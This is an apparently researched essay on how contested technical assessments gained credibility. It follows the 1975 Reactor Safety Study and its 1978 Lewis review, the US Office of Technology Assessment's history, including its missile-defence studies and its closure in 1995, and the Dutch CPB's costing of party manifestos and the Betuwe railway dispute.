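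Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They explained that it mattered no more to the overall result than many other steps, but was heavily criticized because it was mathematically well defined and critics could prove it wrong. On other steps, the two sides could only contradict each other. The report's comparison suggests the error was moderate, since a later analysis by the regulator's staff put the odds of a shutdown failure four or five times higher than the study had.

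In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tested the assumption of independence. It burned through cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the crew had lost control of all 11 relief valves, and the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. A reader of the study would not have picked out fire as an important way for an accident to start.

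### What the team found and what the summary told the public

The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 reactor-years. This was nearly 60 times the one in a million that officials had long assumed and that Rasmussen himself had offered the year before. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would expect a melt every 170 years. The AEC had designed its rules mainly around the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team unexpectedly traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. One important accident path involved a faulty valve arrangement at one of the two plants the team studied in detail. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

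The team also concluded that most meltdowns would harm few people, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactivity or release it slowly. The study therefore partly supported each side, finding meltdowns more likely than promised but their effects milder than the 1957 figures suggested.

The executive summary gave much more weight to the reassuring findings. It compared nuclear accidents with car crashes, air travel, drownings and hurricanes, and nuclear power appeared far safer. The NRC went further in its press release, announcing that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce fatal accidents, and that someone living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident.

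Two features of the charts made the comparison look better than the evidence allowed. They counted only early deaths, from high doses of radiation, and left out the cancers that would appear over decades. Drownings cause no such delayed deaths, but in a reactor accident they could be most of the total. Reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities", and several asked it to mark where the curves for other hazards went from recorded accidents to extrapolation. The team made neither change. Wellock notes that the charts presented well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, and very uncertain calculations as though they were equally solid.

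The main report estimated the risk of reactor accidents, but its summary could easily lead readers to believe that the risk was acceptable, which is a value judgement that fault-tree analysis cannot settle. The study team wrote the summary, and its sponsor wanted to reassure the public. Lewis told the NRC that the summary did not summarise the report but was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the study. Most policymakers and members of the public read only the summary. Once they discovered how much it left out, they had reason to doubt the technical volumes too, even though those volumes had calculated later cancers and given error ranges.

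### The critics

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group whose founders included the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, published the most substantial attack. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), its 200-page review by 13 people, examined, among other things, how Rasmussen's team had treated quality control, meaning the checks on whether builders follow a plant's design. The group had obtained internal memos in which a team member named Gilbert wrote that the team could either look only for evidence that quality control worked or look at the defects inspectors had actually found. Gilbert recommended the second option. The team later left a long section on quality control out of the final report, and the Union's director, Daniel Ford, called this dishonest.

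Critics in Congress had more influence. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear regulation, held hearings on the study in 1976. He was troubled that supporters had used it to help renew the law limiting the industry's liability. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to appoint a panel that included critics and have it write a new summary. The NRC refused to replace the summary, saying that the old one would still represent its authors' views, but agreed to appoint the panel, which was to judge the study, the comments on it and the method.

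### Seven reviewers from different camps

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group. Frank von Hippel of Princeton University had published widely read criticism of the study. Walter Loewenstein came from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry. William Rowe came from the Environmental Protection Agency. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had directed reactor safety research for the AEC and then the NRC. The other two were Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

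An opponent could have objected to how the group was chosen. Lewis drew up the list of members with Saul Levine, the official who had run the study day to day with Rasmussen. In 1978, before the review was finished, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on and explained why in a letter to the NRC's chairman. He pointed out that other members had histories too, including Kouts's time at the AEC and von Hippel's criticism, and he rejected the idea that only people with no experience of a subject could be credible. He relied on known biases balancing each other. That worked here because the biases were public and ran in both directions, and because the members with something to lose signed the result.

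The group met 12 times over a year, heard testimony from industry and critics, and reported in September 1978. Its members called the study a conscientious and honest effort, judged its method sound, and considered the study the most complete picture available of how reactor accidents might happen. They wanted the NRC to use fault and event trees much more widely, especially to identify the most important weaknesses and direct research and inspections at them.

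Lewis and colleagues were much harder on the numbers. The team had said that its estimate of a core melt, one in 17,000, might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from about one in 3,400 to one in 85,000. Lewis and colleagues were certain that five was too small, but could not say what the right factor was, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team had given little credit to operators who improvise their way out of trouble, as the crew at Browns Ferry had, which would make the estimate too high. It had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, which would make the estimate too low. It had also extended results from two plants to about 100 without allowing for how much reactors differ.

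One criticism applies to the choice of experts for any assessment. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the study team had worked honestly on the health effects of radiation but had not included the full range of scientific opinion. Its members agreed too easily, mistook their agreement for knowledge, and so produced an uncertainty range that was too narrow. For example, they assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers regardless of a person's existing risk. If it multiplies the existing risk instead, the estimate of cancer deaths could be up to four times higher.

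The reviewers also found that outsiders had been unable to check the work properly. The report was nearly a foot thick, had no index and sent readers from one appendix to another. Lewis and colleagues found its calculations hard to follow. Outsiders had little time to comment on the draft, and many of the country's experts worked for the reactor industry, where the reviewers thought people surely had some inhibitions about criticising it. The study team answered many good comments defensively or not at all. One company that had reviewed the draft counted 45 deficiencies and found 34 still in the final version.

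The group sided with Rasmussen's team on the charge of dishonesty. The memos showed that the team had rejected the dishonest option, though the group's members thought the team deserved strong disapproval for seriously considering it. In one footnote, von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the group's report. In another, he doubted that the method could ever show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The other members printed both footnotes. They are far shorter than the signed comments in the 1966 report on automation, but they let readers see which points the panel's critic disputed and how much of the report he was willing to sign.

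### What the regulator withdrew

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting the Lewis report's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of the risk as reliable. Staff could still use fault and event trees to compare designs and rank problems. They could also use the study's estimates for such comparisons if they took account of the criticisms, but could not make those estimates the main basis for any regulatory decision. The NRC would also send the Lewis report and the new statement to anyone who asked for a copy of the study.

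Five days later four of the parties appeared in a television episode of *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* titled *Nuclear Reactors*. Kendall said the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had been "essentially" demolished. John Taylor, who ran the reactor business at Westinghouse, insisted that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and meant to use the techniques more effectively. He said reactors were safe because of engineering standards that had never depended on the study. Lewis said that nuclear power was no less safe than people had thought, but that they were less clear about how safe it was. Udall, who had asked for the review, was pleased. He thought Rasmussen was a good scientist who had tried to quantify things that could not be quantified.

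Each man drew the conclusion that suited him, much as the two sides in the whale dispute had done with their committee's report. Unlike those sides, however, all four accepted a finding. None of them defended the study's precision, and Taylor, whose company had benefited from the reassuring numbers, agreed that such a theoretical method had needed a second look. Kendall said he did not think the study dishonest. This was a smaller agreement than the AEC had hoped for in 1972, but both the industry and its critics could work from it.

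### After Three Mile Island

An NRC staff member later recalled that the policy statement had a chilling effect on the staff. Wellock's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the agency, describes the method as dead for two months. On 28 March 1979, a small loss of cooling water at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, made worse by mistakes in the control room, destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important to licensing, rules and research.

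The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers much better than its estimate of how often cores would melt. Lewis and colleagues had cited a count of 659 reactor-years of experience with reactors of this general type, American and foreign. At the study's rate of one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 4 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was about 18 per cent. One accident cannot settle the true rate, and the world may have been unlucky. But the accident gives readers a reason to agree with Lewis and colleagues that the range was too narrow.

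The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the study with a new assessment of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known by its number, NUREG-1150. The first draft, published in February 1987, drew extensive criticism from reviewers and the public. This time the agency changed the analysis as well as the wording, and it issued a second draft in June 1989. The NRC sponsored one review of that draft, and the American Nuclear Society, the professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, sponsored another. Both were broadly positive and advised publishing without any major new analysis. The final report came out in December 1990 and gave uncertainty ranges for its estimates, whereas the 1975 summary had offered a few confident comparisons.

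The NRC's own panel consisted of reactor safety specialists. The agency lists their institutions, which include American universities, a national laboratory and safety bodies in Sweden and West Germany. Foreign regulators were less likely than American officials to feel loyal to the NRC's earlier work. But the agency chose the members for their expertise, whereas in 1977 Congress had pushed it to find critics as well. The second review also came from within the profession. Both reviews were good tests of whether other engineers believed the analysis, but weaker tests of whether opponents of nuclear power did.

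Engineers and regulators accepted the later work and built on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses risk assessment throughout its regulation, together with engineering judgement. Wellock thinks the method recovered partly because people no longer needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology. It could be used to find a bad valve, and a company or a regulator can act on that finding without agreeing about the future of nuclear power.

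Public support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s, and the study did not visibly slow the decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not become a partner in the regulator's assessments either. Its later report, *Nuclear Plant Safety Risks*, still described the group's job as exposing unsafe conditions and practices at nuclear plants. Kendall had explained the underlying disagreement on television in 1979, saying that calculating the overall risk was beyond the engineering science of the day and that operators could make reactors safer without it. Wider error bars and better-chosen reviewers give an opponent with that view no reason to change his mind.

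## Advice to a divided legislature: the US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members of both parties disliked depending on the executive branch for technical facts. In the House debate, Charles Mosher, a Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. In 1977, when the office was already operating, Representative Morris Udall still asked the agency that had published the Reactor Safety Study to review it. Two years later he was chairing the office's board. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents between its opening in early 1974 and 1995, when Congress stopped funding it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

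### A design for two parties

The office's board had three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with every new Congress, and the board appointed the director to a six-year term. According to *Science and Congress*, a history of the agency in The New Atlantis, most studies began with a request from a committee chairman, but the office also wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. The board then decided whether the study should go ahead.

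The office's own analysts did most of the research and writing, with help from contractors. For each major study they assembled an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The office explained in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* that it sought a wide range of views on these panels and did not try to bring the members to consensus. The finished report set out policy options and left Congress to choose among them.

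Unlike the members of Johnson's automation commission, members of the office's panels did not sign its reports and could attack them the day they came out. In return, no panel member could block a finding. The office took sole responsibility for every conclusion and said so in a notice printed beside the panel's names.

The office's weak point was its record of dissent. As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft, and the project team decided which of their criticisms to accept. The director then sent the board a memo with the main criticisms and the office's responses, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Warner wanted panels to be able to publish dissenting comments, as the automation commissioners had done.

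### One study from request to release

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) grew out of a public workshop on robotics in 1981. Robots and computer-controlled machine tools were spreading through American factories, and people were again asking whether machines would put large numbers out of work. Two Senate committees, a House subcommittee on labour standards and the Joint Economic Committee requested a full assessment, and the House science committee endorsed the request.

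Marjory Blumenthal directed a project staff of five, and a 24-member panel advised them. The team held a workshop on labour markets in July 1982, commissioned a survey of training programmes that August, and published preliminary work in March 1983 as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation and the Workplace*. They also drew on 18 case studies, 4 of working conditions and 14 of education and training.

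| Group | Members | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | 3 | United Auto Workers; International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers; AFL-CIO, the national union federation |
| Manufacturers and equipment makers | 8 | IBM; General Electric (a retired vice president); Deere; Lockheed Georgia; Emhart; Cincinnati Milacron; GCA; Automatix |
| Consultancies, finance and law | 4 | William Beeby & Associates; Advanced Technologies Group Services; Paine Webber Mitchell Hutchins; Battle, Fowler, Jaffin & Kheel |
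| Universities | 4 | Michigan; Carnegie-Mellon; MIT; Rensselaer |
| Research, policy and training organisations | 5 | Institute for the Future (chair); Conference Board; SRI International; Work in America Institute; Career Works |

Manufacturers outnumbered unions eight to three on the panel, but this mattered less because the panel did not vote. Advisers and authors overlapped slightly, because Harley Shaiken of MIT sat on the panel and also worked on the study as a contractor.

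The staff did not expect automation to change national employment massively during the 1980s. The machines were spreading quickly, but from a low base, and their abilities were still limited. The staff thought factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. But they warned that automation would worsen unemployment for particular people and regions, and that its long-term effect on the number and kind of jobs could be "enormous". They ranked the effect on working conditions among the most significant issues and thought it largely neglected. Managers could use the new systems to tighten their control and leave workers less room for judgement. A company could quote the forecast for the 1980s and a union could quote the warnings without misrepresenting the report.

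### Neutrality as a way to survive

Few people in the 1970s would have trusted the office with such a study. Its first director, Emilio Daddario, was a former Democratic congressman who had proposed the agency. Several board members placed their own aides on its staff. In May 1977 Daddario resigned, amid press reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the Democrat who chaired the board, had pushed him out to install an aide. Marjorie Holt, a Republican representative, then left the board and complained that Kennedy dominated the office. Kennedy denied trying to take over the agency, and Daddario denied being forced out. Warner reports that critics on the left also complained, calling the office a rubber stamp for the White House.

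The next director was Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, who took staff hiring away from board members. By his account, a senator privately threatened to halve the budget, and Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. He then drew up a list of long-range topics with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included population growth and mentioned contraception, which angered Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the board. Peterson resigned in early 1979 after less than a year and a half.

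John Gibbons, a physicist, kept Peterson's independent staff but gave up the independent agenda. He worked on what the committees requested and kept the office out of controversy. By 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution reported that the office was "considered highly credible by members of both parties", as quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). The project credited this largely to the office avoiding firm positions on policy.

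Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explained the office's neutrality as a strategy. Experts who work for a president serve one person and gain influence by supporting what he already wants. An agency of Congress serves hundreds of members divided by party, chamber and committee, and today's minority may control its budget after the next election, so analysts who help one side win a vote antagonize the other. They can hold strong opinions, as long as they see that showing them would do the agency more harm than good. Bimber compared the office with other congressional agencies, including the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service. His account explains why the office became more careful after its near-collapse in 1977. It also implies that the office would be in most danger when a committee asked about something on which one party had staked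 its reputation.

### The test on missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research towards eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called Star Wars. Gibbons's staff expected questions from Congress and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT who had once worked for the office, to study the proposed weapons. When he was about halfway through, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked the office to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984.

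Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on the boost phase, the few minutes after launch when a missile's engines are burning. The missile is then hot and easy to find, and it has not yet released its warheads. A laser or particle beam based in space might destroy it then, but the attacker decides how long the phase lasts. The largest Soviet missile burned for five minutes and the new American MX for three. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that engineers could build a missile the size of the MX that burned out in under a minute, low enough for the atmosphere to block some of the beams, but with a quarter less payload. Carter judged a perfect or nearly perfect defence so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

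Carter had written a background paper, a type of publication that needed neither an advisory panel nor the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 limit on what the director could spend alone. Board members received it on 23 April 1984, and Pressler released it the next day. Many readers took it for the office's official verdict.

The Pentagon objected at once. In June William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Warner also accused Carter of revealing secrets. Carter and his manager at the office had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned that it touched on sensitive material belonging to other offices, and they published without clearance from those offices. Carter maintained that he could cover the subject fully without secret information because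 the physics was well known. Warner also thought that Carter should never have got the job, because he had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that had attacked the Reactor Safety Study. Warner reported that three groups of experts had listed the paper's technical faults, but he repeated none of them, so his readers could not judge the technical criticisms.

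Gibbons asked three people to weigh the paper against the Pentagon's criticisms: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the paper, and the office did not withdraw it. Warner considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Carter had also thanked Kent by name in the paper's introduction.

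Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) treats the refusal as proof that the office had become independent. The office was independent of the Pentagon, but it had also taken on the most partisan technical question of the decade without any of the safeguards that made its reports acceptable to both parties. Its advisory council told Gibbons not to let that happen again.

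The large study that followed four years later had many safeguards. Congress ordered it by law when Republicans, who had already seen Carter's paper, controlled the Senate. The law required the study to examine whether the system was feasible and whether it could survive a Soviet attack, and lawmakers added a question about its software. The 18-member panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft, McDonnell Douglas and Honeywell, and scientists from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It also included prominent critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin of IBM and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an advisory post on the programme. The Pentagon's missile defence organisation sent its chief scientist as an observer.

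The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, a first missile defence system might be ready between 1995 and 2000. It might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the warheads in a Soviet attack. The staff expected reliable software to be a formidable problem because nobody could test it realistically. Where the missile defence organisation disagreed, they often printed its view beside their own. For example, they warned that nuclear weapons launched from the ground could cripple the defence's satellites, and added that officials believed protective measures could counter this threat.

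Secrecy was a harder problem. The office gave Congress a classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating over what it could publish. The Pentagon would not release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat or attack the system. The office printed their tables of contents, summarised their conclusions, and complained in the preface that the decision "stifles rational public debate". The public could therefore read the most damaging findings but not check the analysis behind them.

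The changes answered most of Warner's complaints about procedure, but the conclusions still disappointed the programme's supporters, and Democrats used the study to argue for cutting the programme. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, said the office had long since lost its pretence of being objective. The same year, Goldman notes, an Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player". Both descriptions had some basis. A legislator interested in hospital technology would have seen an agency that consulted everyone and threatened nobody, while a supporter of missile defence had received unwelcome findings from it three times, counting a more cautious study in 1985.

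### Why Congress closed it

In 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut spending. Within a year they had ended the office's funding, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Henry Hyde, a conservative Republican, had backed a plan to cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and move the rest to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee thought merging the two would damage the research service, and the plan failed.

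One explanation is that closing the office let the new majority show it was willing to abolish a whole agency, starting with one of Congress's own. The closure saved very little, since the office cost about $20 million a year, around one per cent of Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said that other agencies did the same work. He also said that the office had done a good job and employed solid professionals, which suggests that he was not closing it because of its quality.

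Robert Walker, who then chaired the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. A typical report took 18 to 24 months. Former staff replied that they worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which would still be there in two years. The office's own users had already made the same complaint. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, five of the office's analysts examined 18 reports and interviewed current and former congressional staff. Interviewees generally rated the office highly for objectivity and lower for timeliness and ease of reading. Most of the current staff interviewed had time to read only a report's summary, and 8 of the 18 reports lacked an index.

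Resentment over missile defence also mattered, though few Republicans admitted it publicly. The New Atlantis traces the hostility back to Kennedy's time as chairman. But bias cannot be the whole explanation, because a Republican Senate kept funding the office through the worst of the quarrel in 1984 and 1985 and then trusted it with the larger study.

The office also had very few defenders. It worked for committee chairmen, and the chairmen who knew it best had just lost power. Most newly elected members had barely heard of it. Although her organisation wants Congress to rebuild the office, Goldman concludes that it was credible and fair but never became relevant to enough members, and that it closed for lack of demand. Her explanation fits the evidence better than the others because it accounts for how easily a small budget saving could outweigh a good reputation. It also shows a drawback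 of the strategy Bimber described, since analysts who never help one side win may avoid making enemies but also give nobody a strong reason to fight for them.

### Choices behind the options

Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society, raised a different doubt when the office was barely a year old. In *The rhetoric of consensus politics* (1975), a critical review of technology assessment as a whole, he argued that the language of consensus hides political choices. Decisions about what to study, which effects to count and which options are realistic can favour one side long before a panel sees a draft. *Office of Technology Assessment* (2015), a later critique of the agency, cites the article. Richard Sclove made a similar complaint in the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*. He thought the office sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis could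 be objective, and he wanted ordinary citizens to take part in assessments.

The manufacturing study gives this argument some support. The staff opened their summary by asking whether the new machines would eliminate jobs, whether they would make work less humane, and how schools and training programmes should prepare. They did not ask whether government should slow the machines' adoption, which a union might have put first. Although the office avoided recommendations, the staff wrote that American companies' neglect of their manufacturing methods "must be remedied".

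The missile defence panel could likewise agree on what fraction of warheads a system would stop without agreeing on whether it was worth building. A system that stopped a modest fraction would be nearly useless for protecting cities, since the remaining warheads would destroy them. Pentagon officials argued that it would still help deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not be sure which targets their warheads would hit.

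Wynne's criticism applies less to this office than to a body that must agree on its conclusions. The US National Academies usually require their committees to reach consensus and make recommendations. Roger Herdman, the last director of the office, later worked there and told The New Atlantis that the Academies sometimes chose members to avoid conflicting views. The office let its panels disagree and took its questions from elected politicians, whom voters could remove. But its published assessments did not record the panelists' disagreements, so a reader could not tell whether the machinists' representative had objected to anything.

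### Successors

Congress gave part of the work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For a 2002 pilot study of fingerprints and other biometric methods at the border, GAO consulted 35 outside experts. It had produced 16 technology assessments by the end of 2019, when it set up a dedicated science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Congress never passed a law specifically authorizing these assessments and directed the work through the reports that accompany spending bills. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) judged that the team's growth would depend on whether legislators came to trust and rely on it.

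Some members of Congress kept trying to revive the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out. Artificial intelligence has since become a new argument for reviving it. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) and Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) made the case in left-leaning magazines in September and October 2026. On 29 October five representatives introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology. Several of them cited AI as a reason in their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026). Only one of the five, Jay Obernolte of California, is a Republican.

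The sponsors have tried to address the complaint about slowness. The new office would answer urgent questions quickly as well as write long assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. But a quick answer leaves less time for a panel of rivals to read drafts, and Carter's paper came from a hurried request.

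Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could also reopen the original office by funding it. The law lets the office's board subpoena witnesses and documents. The old office apparently never used this power, and companies often talked to its analysts out of trust. An office that studied AI would need company records far more often, and would have to decide what to do when a company refused.

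## A state planning bureau that rival parties use: the Netherlands

Before an election in the Netherlands, many parties submit their plans to a state bureau, the Centraal Planbureau (CPB, or Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis), which publishes estimates of how each plan would affect the budget, jobs and household incomes. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, wrote for committees of Congress and never examined what parties promised voters. Employers and trade unions also use the CPB's forecasts. The CPB mainly studies economic policy, but it has also assessed large transport projects. After a long dispute over one of them, a freight railway, Dutch research institutes agreed on common rules for assessing such projects.

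### A government bureau that ministers may not instruct

In 1945 the minister of economic affairs, Hein Vos, asked the economist Jan Tinbergen to propose a planning bureau, according to CPB's history. Its economists would regularly draft a plan to guide government policy. Employers' federations and non-socialist parties feared losing influence, as Edwin van de Haar recounts in a study of the bureau. The Netherlands never adopted a planned economy, and CPB (2009) calls its Dutch name "somewhat of a misnomer". The bureau adapted to a political system based on consensus, helped by Tinbergen's seat on the Social and Economic Council, where employers, unions and independent experts jointly advise the government. CPB's director has usually been one of those experts.

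The bureau, CPB, belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Its *How we operate* cites an official protocol under which ministers do not instruct it on research methods or report content. Outside assignments may supply at most 20 per cent of its budget. Only governments and international public bodies may give them, so no company or union can pay for a study. ODISSEI's *Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB)* (2024), a guide for social scientists, notes that national unions, employers' federations and individual members of parliament can still ask for one. Frits Bos, an economist at the bureau, thinks that working inside government gives it better information and more effect on daily policy, but makes its independence harder to maintain and harder for outsiders to believe in. The protocol also does not stop a ministry from choosing the question and supplying the data.

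The bureau's forecasts give both sides a starting point in wage bargaining. If CPB expects prices to rise by 2.5 per cent next year and output per hour by 1 per cent, employers can raise wages by about 3.5 per cent without labour taking a larger share of what firms earn. From there, a union may ask for more because workers are scarce, and an employer may offer less because its industry is doing badly.

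### Costing a manifesto

CPB has examined election programmes since 1986. It works from a list of measures that each party submits, not from the published manifesto. The measures must be specific enough for CPB to calculate their effects, so a party that promises to make work pay has to specify a tax rate. *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the costing for the election of 29 October 2025, left out most measures that would change the budget by less than €200 million, and anything the national government could not do itself. It also capped unspecified cuts to the civil service, because a party could otherwise count the savings without saying what it would cut.

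The bureau then measures every plan against the same baseline, its forecast of what will happen if policy does not change. It also assumes that each party can introduce its measures within the next four-year term. CPB admits that this is unrealistic, since the tax authority may need many years to adapt its systems, but the assumption makes the plans comparable. Because of this assumption, CPB tells readers not to treat the results as forecasts. In an earlier edition, *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), it advised them to look at the direction and relative size of the differences between parties rather than the exact figures.

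Parties see results twice before the public does. CPB first reports what each measure would cost or save, discusses this with the party and accepts limited changes. Later the party sees the full results, including the effects on the wider economy, and may adjust its list of measures again. These exchanges stay confidential. When CPB needs a ministry's help to cost a measure, it does not tell the ministry which party proposed the measure.

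CPB works quickly. Its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) gave parties one week to register for that year's early election and asked for their measures by noon on 21 August. Parties got the budget figures on 26 September, the bureau published its analysis on 8 November, and the country voted two weeks later.

The 2025 edition runs to 308 pages, with a comparison of all parties, a chapter on each and a list of every measure. Readers can download the data behind the charts. The chapter on JA21, a right-wing party, shows why the baseline is useful. Public spending on health care stood at €119.8 billion in 2026 and would reach €135.8 billion in 2030 under unchanged policy, or €126.4 billion under JA21's plan. An opponent can correctly call the plan a cut of €9.4 billion from the baseline, and the party can correctly call it a rise of €6.6 billion from 2026. The table gives voters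 the figures for both comparisons. The chapter also reports, less welcomely for the party, that its overhaul of taxes and benefits would make paid work less attractive and help reduce total hours worked by 1.4 per cent in the long run.

### The Betuwe line

The Betuwe line is a freight railway from the port of Rotterdam to the German border. In 1992 the transport ministry hired the consultancy Knight Wendling to estimate what the country would lose if nobody built it. The Tweede Kamer's *Reconstructie Betuweroute* (2004), an inquiry by the lower house of parliament, found that the ministry had told the consultants which two traffic forecasts to compare. Both came from the national railway company, which favoured the line. They predicted that trains would carry 65 million tonnes in 2010 with the line and 5 million without it, and the company had never properly justified the lower figure. Knight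 Wendling concluded that without the line the country would lose 40,000 to 50,000 jobs and 33 to 46 billion guilders.

Finance ministry officials had doubts, and a committee of senior officials asked CPB to check the study. CPB found that the consultants had counted "image effects", a supposed boost to the country's appeal to investors, which made each tonne of freight worth four or five times the usual amount. Without these effects the gain fell to between 7 and 12 billion guilders. But CPB kept the traffic forecasts. The ministries had not asked it to replace them, and its staff felt they lacked the time and expertise. In May 1993 CPB reported that the investment seemed economically sound even on fairly conservative assumptions.

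The bureau tested some of its own assumptions. One was the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future benefits. Lowering it from 6 to 5 per cent raised the gain modestly, while counting benefits until 2025 instead of 2010 nearly doubled the gain. The line would break even if it carried 17 million tonnes in 2010, or 33 million if less of its freight came from foreign routes.

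In September 1994 Muller, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, calculated that the line would make a large loss. He objected that the estimates included the benefits of a northern branch line but not its cost, and that CPB had barely checked the consultants' data. Eijgenraam, an economist at CPB, told the newspaper Trouw that the 1993 report should never have called the project profitable. Within weeks the two sides agreed that such a study must count all investment, public and private. A joint note by CPB and the Netherlands Economic Institute (NEI), which had also criticised the first study, then settled much of the method. A government review committee still declined to use new calculations, saying that many people could no longer follow the dispute, and recommended building the line.

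CPB changed its conclusion in March 1995 because costs had risen and existing tracks could carry more freight than it had assumed. It suggested building the harbour section first, for about 2.5 billion guilders, and postponing the rest of the line, which would cost another 5 billion, perhaps for ten or twenty years. Officials mocked this as the bureau's "half-pregnant" option. A note to the prime minister described the draft as very dangerous, because opponents would embrace it. The cabinet went ahead with the whole line, and CPB published its analysis anyway.

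The rule against instructions had protected the bureau's right to publish an awkward finding, but it did not make ministers use that finding. Ministers could also quote a new private institute, Nyfer, which had just put the return on the investment at about 600 per cent. The transport minister welcomed Nyfer's report, although CPB objected that Nyfer had not studied the Betuwe line at all.

### Common rules for the next railway

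The transport and economic affairs ministries then started a research programme on how to assess such projects, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluation of infrastructural projects*. The programme ended with a guideline, *Evaluatie van infrastructuurprojecten* (Eijgenraam, Koopmans and Tang, 2000). Eijgenraam had conceded the bureau's mistake six years earlier. The guideline calls for a full cost-benefit analysis of every large project, with explicit estimates of its indirect economic effects. It recommends adding a premium to the discount rate for the project's own risk. It also recommends considering flexible ways of investing, as CPB had done when it proposed building in stages.

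A hypothetical case shows how far such rules can help. A port wants to build a freight line that would cost €1 billion and run for 30 years, and the villages along the route oppose it. Both sides accept that each tonne carried is worth €3 to the country. The port expects 30 million tonnes a year and uses a discount rate of 4 per cent, which gives a net gain of about €560 million. The villages expect 20 million tonnes a year and use a rate of 6 per cent, which gives a net loss of about €170 million.

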